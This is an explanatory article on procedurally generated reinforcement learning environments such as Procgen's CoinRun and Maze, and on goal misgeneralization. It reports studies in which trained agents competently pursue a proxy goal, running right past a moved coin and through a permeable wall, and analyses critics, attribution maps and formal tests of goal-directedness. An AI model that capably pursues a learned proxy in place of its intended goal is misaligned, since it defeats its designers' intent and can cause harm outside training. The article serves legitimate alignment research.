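# Procedurally generated reinforcement learning environments and the goal features they leave fixed

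## How generated levels are made and used to train agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, often a video game or a simulated world, and receives a numerical reward when something goes well. Over millions of steps, a learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. In a procedurally generated environment, another program, the level generator, builds the levels the agent plays. A level is one complete instance of the environment, with its own layout, objects and starting position for the agent. The generator turns a random seed, which is a whole number, into a level. Different seeds give different levels, so the supply is practically endless.

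Researchers turned to generators of this kind in the late 2010s because agents trained on a handful of levels tended to memorize them. An agent that meets thousands of levels has to learn something more general, such as how to jump over a saw wherever it stands. But some properties have the same value in every level that a generator can produce, and these are its fixed features. If the object that gives the reward always stands in the same place, heading for that place and heading for that object earn the same reward throughout training. The best-known case is CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agents mostly ran past it. They could still play the game well, but they had learned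 to pursue a goal other than the intended one, which is called goal misgeneralization.

### Policies, rewards and returns

At each timestep the agent receives an observation, which in these games is a small image of the screen, and picks an action, such as a jump to the right. The environment then advances one step and returns a reward, which in many of these games is almost always zero. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, usually as a probability for each available action. An episode is one run through a level, from the start until something ends it.

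The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for a little less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive timesteps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. The CoinRun experiments described below all use γ = 0.999. This small discount compounds over a long level. At the start of the level, a coin worth 10 counts for about 9.5 if the agent reaches it in 50 steps and about 6.1 if it takes 500. A detour therefore reduces the discounted reward even in a game with no explicit penalty for time.

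Most of the experiments train agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates from the current observation how much return is still to come. After a batch of play, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. It also moves the critic's estimates towards the returns the agent actually obtained. To keep training stable, PPO limits how much one round of updates can change the action probabilities. In the agents of Langosco and colleagues, the actor and critic were small networks on top of a shared image-processing network.

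The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue. In this loop, only the rewards the agent receives on its training levels represent that goal, so it matters a great deal which levels it trains on. Each generator has a level distribution, which sets the probability of each level, and training optimizes the policy for a high average return over levels drawn from that distribution.

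Researchers can then test whether the agent has learned something general in two ways. The first is to draw new levels from the same generator. Because the distribution is the same, a drop in score means that the agent overfit, or memorized its training levels. The second is out-of-distribution testing, in which researchers change the generator, for instance so that it puts the coin elsewhere, and test the agent on levels that training could never have contained. Early work on generated levels dealt almost entirely with overfitting.

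### The 2018 CoinRun study

The standard benchmark of the 2010s was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. Researchers trained and tested each agent on the same game, which starts nearly the same way every time. A high score could therefore mean either that the agent had learned to play or that it had more or less memorized a sequence of moves.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun to test whether agents can play levels they haven't trained on. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on an unlimited supply, with each episode's level generated from a new random seed. They trained each agent for 256 million timesteps, then tested it without further learning for 10,000 episodes on its training levels and 10,000 on new ones. They repeated the experiment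 five times with new training sets.

*Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the study, gives the average episode length as 100 timesteps, so training lasted about 2.5 million episodes. An agent with 100 levels therefore played each one about 25,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 160 times. The agent with the unbounded supply played roughly two million different levels, nearly all of them once.

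Cobbe and colleagues ran the experiment with two network designs, a simple one with three convolutional layers (Nature-CNN) and a deeper one (IMPALA-CNN). These are some of their average scores, as percentages of levels solved:

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
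| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all the levels they had trained on but only two thirds of new ones, a gap of about 33 percentage points. The deeper network closed most of the gap by 4,000 levels. The simpler network still had a 12-point gap at 4,000 levels and a small gap at 16,000. The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In RandomMazes, a maze game from the same study in which the agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99% of their training levels and 87% of new ones. The gap disappeared only at around 128,000 levels.

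With the number of training levels fixed at 500, several methods from other parts of machine learning also helped narrow the gap. These were penalizing large network weights, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, covering random rectangles of the image with random colours, and normalizing the signals inside the network. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of them.

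These measures, like the rest of the study, compare levels from the same generator. In CoinRun, the coin is at the far right of both the training and test levels. A score of 98% on new levels shows that the agent can get past obstacles in arrangements it hasn't seen before, but an agent that ignores the coin could get the same score.

### The Procgen suite

The OpenAI group that made CoinRun soon extended the approach to more games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games, each with its own generator. Four are platform games (CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper), three take place in mazes (Maze, Heist and Chaser), and four involve shooting from a ship (StarPilot, BossFight, Plunder and CaveFlyer). The other five are Dodgeball, FruitBot, Miner, Leaper and BigFish, and several of these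 borrow from old arcade games.

All 16 games share one interface, so the same agent design can train on any of them. Each observation is a 64×64-pixel colour image. The 15 actions correspond to button combinations, and in games that need fewer, the extra ones do nothing. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation leads to the same result. The variety between episodes comes from the levels.

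A seed completely determines a level. The documentation of *Procgen Benchmark* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes two settings that control which levels an agent can meet: the lowest seed and the number of levels. With a lowest seed of 0 and 500 levels, the agent trains only on seeds 0 to 499. Setting the number of levels to 0 removes the limit. These settings make it easy to build separate training and test sets, and to reproduce someone else's.

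The protocol for measuring generalization has a hard and an easy setting. On the hard setting, agents train on 500 levels for 200 million timesteps. On the easy setting, meant for people with less computing power, they train on 200 levels for 25 million timesteps. Both settings test agents on the full distribution of levels. "Hard" and "easy" describe the distribution as a whole, and individual levels within each vary a lot in difficulty. On the hard setting, the learning algorithm runs 256 copies of the game in parallel and updates the networks after every 256 steps in each copy, so 200 million timesteps make about 3,000 rounds of play and updating. One such run took Cobbe and colleagues about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

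They chose 500 levels because agents only begin to generalize at around that number. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the announcement of the suite, reports that agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels in every game before they generalized to new ones. In some games, closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000. Langosco and colleagues later used 100,000 levels for CoinRun, far more than either figure, so a shortage of levels is a poor explanation for their agents' behavior.

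Another experiment in the Procgen paper shows why generated levels became so popular. Agents played a fixed sequence of levels instead of randomly chosen ones, starting again from the first level after each failure, roughly as in an Atari game. They became good at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Shuffling the order then showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

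The other result is that in many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding more levels raised agents' scores on the training levels themselves. In most of machine learning, training performance falls as the training set grows. The authors attribute the improvement to an implicit curriculum, in which agents get their first rewards on easy levels and what they learn there carries over to harder ones. They also trained PPO agents without easier levels, using a single hand-picked difficult level in each of eight games, including CoinRun and Maze. The average return was 0 after 200 million timesteps. In CoinRun, the implicit curriculum probably teaches agents to run to the right, since that is nearly all it takes to get the coin in the easiest levels.

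### What the generators vary

The generators control the level's layout, the choice of artwork and backgrounds, and where and when enemies and other objects appear. The designers said they aimed to give the generators as much freedom as each game's basic design allows.

The layouts come from a few standard techniques. CaveFlyer and Jumper use cellular automata. The generator starts from a grid of solid and empty cells and repeatedly updates each cell based on its neighbours until caves and passages form. Climber and Ninja add platforms one at a time, placing each where the player can reach it. Some generators also change quantities the player cannot see directly, such as the health of the enemy ship in BossFight.

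Generators usually place an object by picking among the valid positions with equal probability. Some games add constraints. Heist places keys and locks at random, but only in arrangements the player can solve. Jumper never puts two obstacles side by side, because they could block the way. Chaser puts its three large stars in different quadrants of the maze.

Agents learn from the levels a generator actually produces, which can differ from what its designers think it produces. Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99% of the levels in each game were solvable. According to the *Procgen Benchmark* documentation, however, about 7% of Jumper levels end after a single step because the player starts on top of an obstacle or the goal, and nearly all of these give no reward. The maintainers left this and other known faults in place so that new results remain comparable with published ones.

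### A CoinRun level and a Maze level

The CoinRun generator builds each level through a series of random choices that the seed determines. In the 2018 version, it first draws a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high each one is, and how often obstacles occur. The generator chooses a type for each section and places crates and obstacles such as stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. The player starts on the far left, and the coin is on the far right.

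The agent dies if it touches a saw or an enemy, or falls into a chasm. In the Procgen version, the coin gives a reward of 10 and nothing else gives any reward. The episode ends when the agent takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 timesteps. An optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 timesteps to finish, depending on the level.

The generator always places the coin at the far right of the level rather than at random. Reaching the right-hand end is therefore a proxy goal for collecting the coin, meaning that the two goals call for much the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The camera makes them even harder to tell apart. By default the image is centred on the player, so in a long level the coin is off the screen at the start, and even an agent that is seeking the coin has to run right for a while before it can see it.

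There is a curious number in the Procgen paper that bears on this. To average scores across games, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each game's return R as

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

and they find R_min by training an agent with blanked-out images. It measures what an agent can get without seeing anything. For CoinRun R_min is 5 and R_max is 10. Since an episode yields either 10 or nothing, a blind agent collects the coin in about half of all levels. It would be tempting to put this down to the coin's fixed position, but Maze has a hard-setting R_min of 4, and there the goal moves around. A fair number of levels in both games are simply easy.

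In Maze, the player is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right and is rewarded only for reaching a piece of cheese. The generator first picks the size of the maze, from 3×3 to 25×25 with equal probability. It then applies Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off from its neighbours. The algorithm goes through the walls between neighbouring cells in random order and removes a wall only if no path yet connects the cells on either side. In the finished maze, exactly one path connects any two cells, so there are no loops and no unreachable cells. Finally, the generator puts the cheese at a random spot.

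Unlike the standard CoinRun generator, the standard Maze generator varies the goal's position, so an agent that always went to the same corner would do badly. To get a failure in Maze comparable to the one in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had to modify the game so that the cheese stayed in one place.

The 2018 study that introduced CoinRun also included CoinRun-Platforms, in which several coins are scattered at random across the platforms of a larger level. Each coin gives a reward of 1, and collecting all of them gives another 9. The agent has to explore and sometimes backtrack, because running straight to the right collects only the coins along the way. This game was much harder to learn. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 2 billion timesteps, about eight times as long as in CoinRun, but training took about 6 billion to converge. They had designed CoinRun to be tractable for the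 algorithms of the day, and placing a single coin at the end of the level surely helped. The group's later set of 16 games, Procgen, includes CoinRun but not CoinRun-Platforms.

### Incompetence and the wrong goal

An agent may fail on an unfamiliar level because its skills do not carry over, for example by running into a wall until time is up or jumping into a chasm. It may also clear every obstacle but reliably go to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call the first a capability generalization failure and the second goal misgeneralization. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

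"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralization as an agent getting a low reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward from the one it trained on. This can happen even when the reward function has no flaws, as in CoinRun, where the designers want the agent to get the coin and reward it only for doing so.

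The awkward part is "appears to optimize". To make it precise, the authors take over a test for goal-directed behaviour from earlier work by Laurent Orseau, one of their number, and others. The test compares two explanations for an observed trajectory τ, meaning the record of what the agent did. On one explanation, τ comes from something that pursues a goal. Its probability is an average over many possible reward functions R, weighted by how plausible each one is beforehand:

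p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

The other explanation is that τ comes from a "device", a fixed rule for reacting to observations without pursuing a goal, and p_dev(τ) is the corresponding average over such rules. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the changed environment is low and p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ).

The definition was tested in a 20-by-20 grid, with trajectories constructed for the purpose. In one set, the agent took the shortest path to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that this behaviour was goal-directed, the same as for an agent that went to the correct square. In another set, the agent wandered at random until it came upon a route it had memorized, and the probability was 0.07. The test therefore separated competent from incompetent failure in a case where the answer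 was known in advance. The paper acknowledges that the test is not much use in larger environments, where it is hard to say beforehand which goals are plausible and the sums quickly become too large to compute. For CoinRun, the agent's goal was inferred from where it went.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the problem without relying on rewards, so their definition applies to any learning system. They count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. The model need not represent the goal internally, and the same behaviour can fit several goals. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the behaviour fits some other goal but not the intended one, even though the model is capable of achieving the intended goal there. By "capable" they mean that a little further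 training or prompting, compared with learning the task from scratch, would make the model perform it well. They call this a provisional definition.

The added condition matters in games like CoinRun. Suppose the generator puts the coin on a high ledge that the agent can reach only with a kind of jump that no training level required. An agent that runs past underneath misses the coin but competently reaches the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues could count this as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would do so only if the agent could quickly learn the jump. Otherwise, they would call it a capability failure, whatever goal the agent seemed to have.

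## The CoinRun failure and what the agent had learned

Public discussion of failures like this goes back at least to 2016, years before anyone trained an agent that showed one, and mostly concerned hypothetical, very capable systems. In June 2021, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) described four cases in ordinary game-playing agents in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post on the LessWrong forum with an accompanying preprint. CoinRun became the best known of the four. They called the problem "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah proposed "goal misgeneralization" instead, and Langosco and colleagues adopted that term for their 2022 paper at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

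### Moving the coin

The agent was ordinary for its time. It was trained with PPO on the hard setting of CoinRun for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 generated levels, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. It used an IMPALA-type convolutional network, like the deeper network in the 2018 study. Langosco and colleagues left out the recurrent part of the original IMPALA design, which carries information between timesteps, so the agent had no memory and chose each action from a single image. In every training level, the coin was next to the wall at the right-hand end.

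For the test, the researchers changed the generator to put the coin at a random place the agent could reach. The agent got no further training on these levels. It still jumped and dodged its way to the right-hand end, and it generally ignored the coin.

The agent has no memory, which limits what this behavior shows about its goal. The camera follows the player, so a coin the agent has passed soon scrolls off the left edge of the image. After that, nothing in the agent's input shows that there was a coin, and an agent without memory could not know to turn back. The stronger evidence comes from moments when the coin is on the screen and the agent keeps running.

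The result has held across several training runs. In the conference version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across ten random seeds. jbkjr and Langosco also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published, and it too ran to the end of the level unless it happened to hit the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own modification of the game. When they put the coin in the middle of the level, their agent typically ignored it and scored badly.

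The conference version says this behaviour "demonstrates" that the agent learned to move right rather than to move to the coin. A revised version, which adds Orseau as an author, says "suggests". The weaker verb seems right because several descriptions fit an agent that runs to the end of a level. The paper mentions one alternative, that the agent heads for a tall, left-facing wall.

Langosco and colleagues count two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, it misses the coin but reaches the end. It has to reach the end because an agent that falls into a chasm halfway has not shown what it would have done later. Their conference slides include a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

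### Collecting the coin by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it fairly often, because it has to cross the whole level and will run into the coin if it is on the agent's path. A raw success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent was after the coin.

Langosco and colleagues deal with this by working out how often an agent would capture an invisible coin. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent running through the levels would touch an invisible coin in 40 out of 100. An agent that ignores the coin would then miss it in 60, so a measured failure rate of 60% would be the highest that ignoring the coin could produce.

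The measured rate was lower than this baseline, even for agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level. The coin may have weakly attracted the agent, or the difference may come from how failures were counted. An agent that dies before reaching either the coin or the end has missed the coin but does not count as a case of goal misgeneralization, so deaths lower the measured rate even if the coin has no effect on the agent. The paper gives no breakdown that would separate these explanations.

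In a later replication, reported in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the same number of levels and for the same number of timesteps as in the original experiment, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random position. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. Their baseline agent, which ignores the screen and picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, did nearly as well, collecting it in 55.50%.

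With 50,000 levels, the standard error of the trained agent's score is about 0.2 percentage points, so the margin of 3.63 points is far too large to be sampling noise. The trained agent must have been doing something that the baseline was not. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent had merely learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, and they looked at its behaviour to check. In one short level, the agent jumps past the coin, reaches the wall and keeps jumping up and down against it, with the coin still visible behind the agent. This is better evidence than a case where the coin has scrolled out of sight, because even an agent without memory had the information it needed to go back.

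They also show a level in which the agent stays on the left, short of some monsters, and never reaches the coin or the end. Some of the remaining 41% of levels are therefore capability failures.

Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs considerably from the original. One of the original paper's authors confirmed to them that it had used a different baseline, and called their scoring reasonable. The two baselines also measure different things. Making the coin invisible removes the agent's information about the coin but not its skill at the game. The random right-mover lacks that skill too, so an agent can beat it by playing better, by seeking the coin, or both. The 3.63 points therefore don't measure how strongly the coin attracts the agent. Measuring that would require running the same trained agent through the same levels twice, once with the coin visible and once with it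 hidden.

Armstrong and colleagues had an additional stake in the comparison, since their paper presents a proprietary remedy and contrasts it with the standard agent. But on the point relevant here, their observations match the other two groups'.

### What the critic had learned

This kind of agent has an actor and a critic, and either could have caused the failure. The critic might have learned that coins are valuable while the actor failed to follow it, or the actor might have been following a critic that had learned something else. Langosco and colleagues examined the two separately.

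To examine the critic, the researchers collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without, and compared the average value the critic gave them. The value was much higher at the end of the level than at the beginning or in the middle. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage.

This makes sense because the critic trained on the returns the agent later obtained. In every training level, an agent close to the end wall was also close to the coin and had passed most of the dangers. The wall predicts the reward as well as the coin does, and it is much larger on the screen. A critic that relies on the wall makes the same predictions in training as one that relies on the coin, so training error could not push it from one to the other.

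The paper also presents attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel of an image affects the critic's output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The paper treats this evidence cautiously because the maps sometimes gave saws a positive influence on value, which is hard to explain, and because the coin may still matter somewhat. Comparing images with and without a coin gives better evidence, since it measures the coin's effect directly.

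In an earlier attempt, which was less clear, jbkjr and Langosco applied published interpretability tools to the critic of the agent they had borrowed. The critic seemed to assign positive value to the coin in an ordinary level, but generally not in levels where the coin had been moved. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of both Procgen and the study behind these tools, replied in the comments that the borrowed agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks some grey squares in the corner of the image. The test levels therefore differed from the training levels in more than the coin's position. Hilton also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the modified levels to choose which of the network's features to examine. They might therefore have missed a coin-detecting feature that still carried some value.

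*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to a PPO agent in Crafter, a richer game in which the player gathers resources and has to eat and drink to survive. It changes one thing about a state, holds everything else fixed and records how the critic's estimate moves. The estimates reflected the rules for when the player can collect a diamond and the effect of food and water on health. PPO critics can evidently learn such details when they affect the return. The CoinRun critic's insensitivity to the coin probably has more to do with the training levels, where the coin added no information beyond what the wall already gave.

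### Running through the wall

The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and the actor ran to the wall. But in a normal level the wall also stops the agent, so an actor that has learned to reach the wall ends up in the same spot as one that has learned to keep moving right. The actor's run to the wall therefore doesn't show that it was doing what the critic rated highly.

To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An actor that followed its critic should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. In the episode shown in the paper, the critic's estimate peaks at around timestep 35, when the agent is just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The agent then runs on into places that its critic rates lower.

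The two can disagree like this because the critic does not choose actions and affects the actor only through PPO's updates. In training, the agent could never get past the wall, so no experience could have taught it to stop there. The critic had learned to predict reward from the wall, and the actor had learned to move right, which in training always led to the wall. The authors call the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They conclude that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

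The experiment rules out the wall as the actor's goal, but it can't show that the actor is trying to get anywhere. The images beyond the wall are unlike anything the agent trained on, and an agent that moves right by default would also have passed through the wall 114 times out of 114.

### Agents and devices

Under the formal definition, behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization only if it fits a goal better than it fits a fixed rule, or "device". The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things mechanically and others by what those things want. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a desire to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally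 simple. For the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, the mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, so it is far simpler to say that the network wants to win at Go.

Orseau and colleagues put this into mathematical form and tried it out on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. A device, in their set-up, is a rule that picks the next move from the last move and the kind of cell directly ahead. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules. An agent is something that heads for one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. The two explanations start out equally probable, and the triangle's path then shifts the balance:

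P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

The comparison classed a triangle that went straight to a balloon as an agent. It did the same for one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because few simple rules would have got it there at all. It classed a triangle running in circles as a device, along with one that followed the walls, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the wall-follower's path better than a goal of avoiding walls does.

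Langosco and colleagues used the same method in their 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were all the accessible squares, each equally likely beforehand, and the intended goal, which could change between trajectories. Devices again responded only to their last move and the cell ahead. The table below shows the results for all four kinds of constructed trajectory. The middle columns give negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

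| Trajectory | Goal explanation, −log p_agt | Device explanation, −log p_dev | P(agent \| τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to a goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the training position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves until a memorized route turns up | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

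Neither explanation accounts well for the random moves, though the device explanation does slightly better. The goal explanation does much better in the other rows.

This result was unsurprising. The starting square was random, and a device that sees only the cell in front of it cannot determine its position in the grid, so it could not reliably take the shortest path to one particular square. If devices could also see their coordinates, a table with one move for every square would be enough to do this, and the result would depend on how improbable the observer considered such a table beforehand. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

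Langosco and colleagues admit that the test is difficult to use in larger environments such as CoinRun, and that some things, like systems of several agents, do not fit naturally into either category.

Later measures try to avoid some of these problems. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts from one known utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. For each average score that a policy could attain, it takes the most random policy that attains it, and checks how well the best of these predicts the actual behaviour. This avoids having to define a set of devices. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead builds on the idea that a goal-directed policy should do well under many different reward functions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a language model by how fully it uses its abilities. Full use scores 1, even if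 the model does the task badly, and random performance scores 0. A measure like this would give a CoinRun agent a low score for coin collecting if the agent could easily reach the coin but ran past it.

In practice, a much simpler check may be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained agents in maze games and then scored them again with a reward for the suspected proxy goal that was not used in training. In one game, this reward was 1 the first time the mouse reached the corner. The scores indicated that agents which did badly on the intended goal were still capable enough to pursue the proxy. The drawback is that someone has to guess the proxy first.

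### A goal or a habit

One might object that "move right" is a habit, and that calling it a goal overstates the result. Moving right led to the coin in every training level, so PPO made it increasingly probable. An agent trained this way could learn a tendency to press one button without having anything that deserves to be called a goal. The wall-following triangle supports the objection, since its behaviour looks purposeful but it is still classified as a device. So does the random right-mover in the replication, which has no goal in any sense and collected nearly as many coins as the trained agent.

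The usual reply is that Langosco and colleagues define a goal by behaviour that looks like optimization, whatever produces it. They say their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization", in which a trained model itself searches for actions that achieve some objective. Describing a model in terms of goals can be useful even if it does no such search. AlphaGo's policy network also just maps positions to moves, but the easiest way to predict its moves is still to assume that it is trying to win.

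The agent also learned to avoid hazards as it moves right. An agent trained on blank images collects the coin in about half of normal CoinRun levels, whereas the better agents in the 2018 study solved 98%. The difference comes from reacting to saws, enemies and chasms, which the trained agent still does when the coin is placed elsewhere. "Get as far right as possible without dying" therefore predicts its behaviour much better than "press right".

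Even so, CoinRun is a weak example of a learned goal. "Get as far right as possible" is hardly simpler than "go right, and jump when something is in the way", so the actor is roughly comparable to Dennett's thermostat. The permeable wall weakens the example further, because it shows no place where the agent would stop. The modified Maze game, in which the cheese stayed in the top right corner during training, is a better example. Every maze needs a different route to that corner, so no preference for one direction would get the mouse there. Adam Shimi made a similar point in the comments on the 2021 post, writing that finding the corner seems considerably more complex than always moving right.

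A more radical position is that there is no fact of the matter. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measurement can establish objectively whether a system is goal-directed. Measurements can only show how well a particular formal model fits the system. One reason they give is that goals can be described more or less finely. For example, a mouse looking for cheese in a grid might want a particular piece or any piece, and it might or might not still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. Each extra condition defines a slightly different goal, and the same behaviour may fit many of them. They also point out that if the grid contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting it, so wandering at random looks the same as searching.

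The CoinRun agent's behaviour in training fits several goals, including "reach the coin", "reach the wall", "reach the end of the level" and "move right". Tests with the coin moved rule out "reach the coin", and tests with a permeable wall rule out "reach the wall" and "reach the end of the level", at least for the actor. Further tests could divide "move right" into narrower goals, for instance by checking whether the agent would take a safe path left to get further right later. Hilton wrote in 2021 that there was "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. This is surely a better description than trying to get the coin, but the agent that ran through the wall did not stop at the end of the level.

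The main finding still holds. Langosco and colleagues say that for their purposes it is enough to show that a plausible proxy goal exists, and they present "move right" as a hypothesis about the agent's behaviour. But Rajcic and Søgaard's argument counts against the stronger claim that the network contains one definite wrong goal that determines what it will do in any new situation.

On the weaker reading, a goal is worth attributing to an agent if it helps predict what the agent will do in untested levels. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict how agents will behave in unfamiliar environments from how they were trained. It covers agents from more than 100 different training pipelines, many with several stages, and tests each agent in more than 250 such environments. Its proposed method, latent policy gradients, fits the observed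 behaviour well.

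## What training on generated levels can and cannot tell apart

The CoinRun agent learned to run right because the coin was always at the end of its training levels, so running right never lost it any reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formalizes when this can happen. It sorts levels by whether pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward, and relates the risk of goal misgeneralization to the proportion of levels where it does.

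### Levels that separate two goals

The account covers every level the game could contain, including those that a particular generator never produces and so have probability zero. A goal is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step of play. The comparison is between the intended goal, whose rewards the agent receives in training, and a proxy goal, whose rewards it never receives.

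For a policy π and a level θ, V_goal(π; θ) is the average discounted return under the intended goal, and V_proxy(π; θ) is the same under the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal there is also best for the intended goal:

argmax_π V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_goal(π; θ)

Here argmax means the set of policies with the highest return, and ⊆ means that the left set is contained in the right one. In a standard CoinRun level, an agent that reaches the right-hand end as fast as possible also gets the coin as fast as possible. The level is therefore non-distinguishing for the proxy "reach the right-hand end", and training in it can never select against that proxy.

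A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than a constant C:

V_goal(π; θ) < max_π′ V_goal(π′; θ) − C

Suppose the coin is on a ledge halfway along the level, above the fastest route. An agent that goes straight to the end gets no reward, while the best policy gets nearly the full reward, so the level is distinguishing even for a large C. If C is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. If C is larger, a level can also be neither, because pursuing the proxy loses some reward but no more than C.

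Under the first condition, every policy that is best for the proxy must also be best for the intended goal, but the reverse need not hold. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the coin and the proxy is "reach the coin by the upper route". An agent that pursues this proxy gets the full reward, so the level is non-distinguishing, even though a coin-seeking agent might take the lower route. The definitions are one-sided because they are meant to show whether training discourages the proxy.

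The paper's full name for the other kind of level is "possibly" distinguishing, because only some of the policies that are best for the proxy need to do badly at the intended goal. Suppose the coin blocks a narrow passage. Touching it ends the episode, so no policy can reach the right-hand end, and all policies are equally good at the proxy, with a return of zero. The level is distinguishing because one of these policies stands still at the start and never gets the coin. But an agent that always runs right takes the coin and gets the full reward. The level therefore discourages some ways of pursuing the proxy, but not running right, which is what a CoinRun agent actually learns.

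Moving the goal object does not always make a level distinguishing either. In one of the paper's games, a mouse looks for cheese in a 13-by-13 maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. The generator puts a wall on each square with 25% probability and does not check whether a path remains. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy gets zero, so nothing can be learned from the level. Random placement can also put the cheese in the corner. The real share of distinguishing levels is therefore slightly lower than the share of levels with randomly placed cheese, so the paper treats its figures as approximate.

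### How a wrong goal can survive training

The paper describes the move from training to deployment as a change in the distribution of levels. Distinguishing levels have a total probability of α in training and a larger total probability of β in deployment. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1. A CoinRun agent that trains with the coin at the end of the level and then plays levels with the coin in a random place roughly fits this case, with α exactly 0.

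Real training also never finds the best policy, so the paper assumes only that training ends with a policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Theorem 1 concerns the case where α ≤ ε. In that case, there is a policy that

- comes within ε of the best possible return on the training levels,
- is the best possible policy for the proxy goal in deployment, and
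- falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal in deployment by more than β·C.

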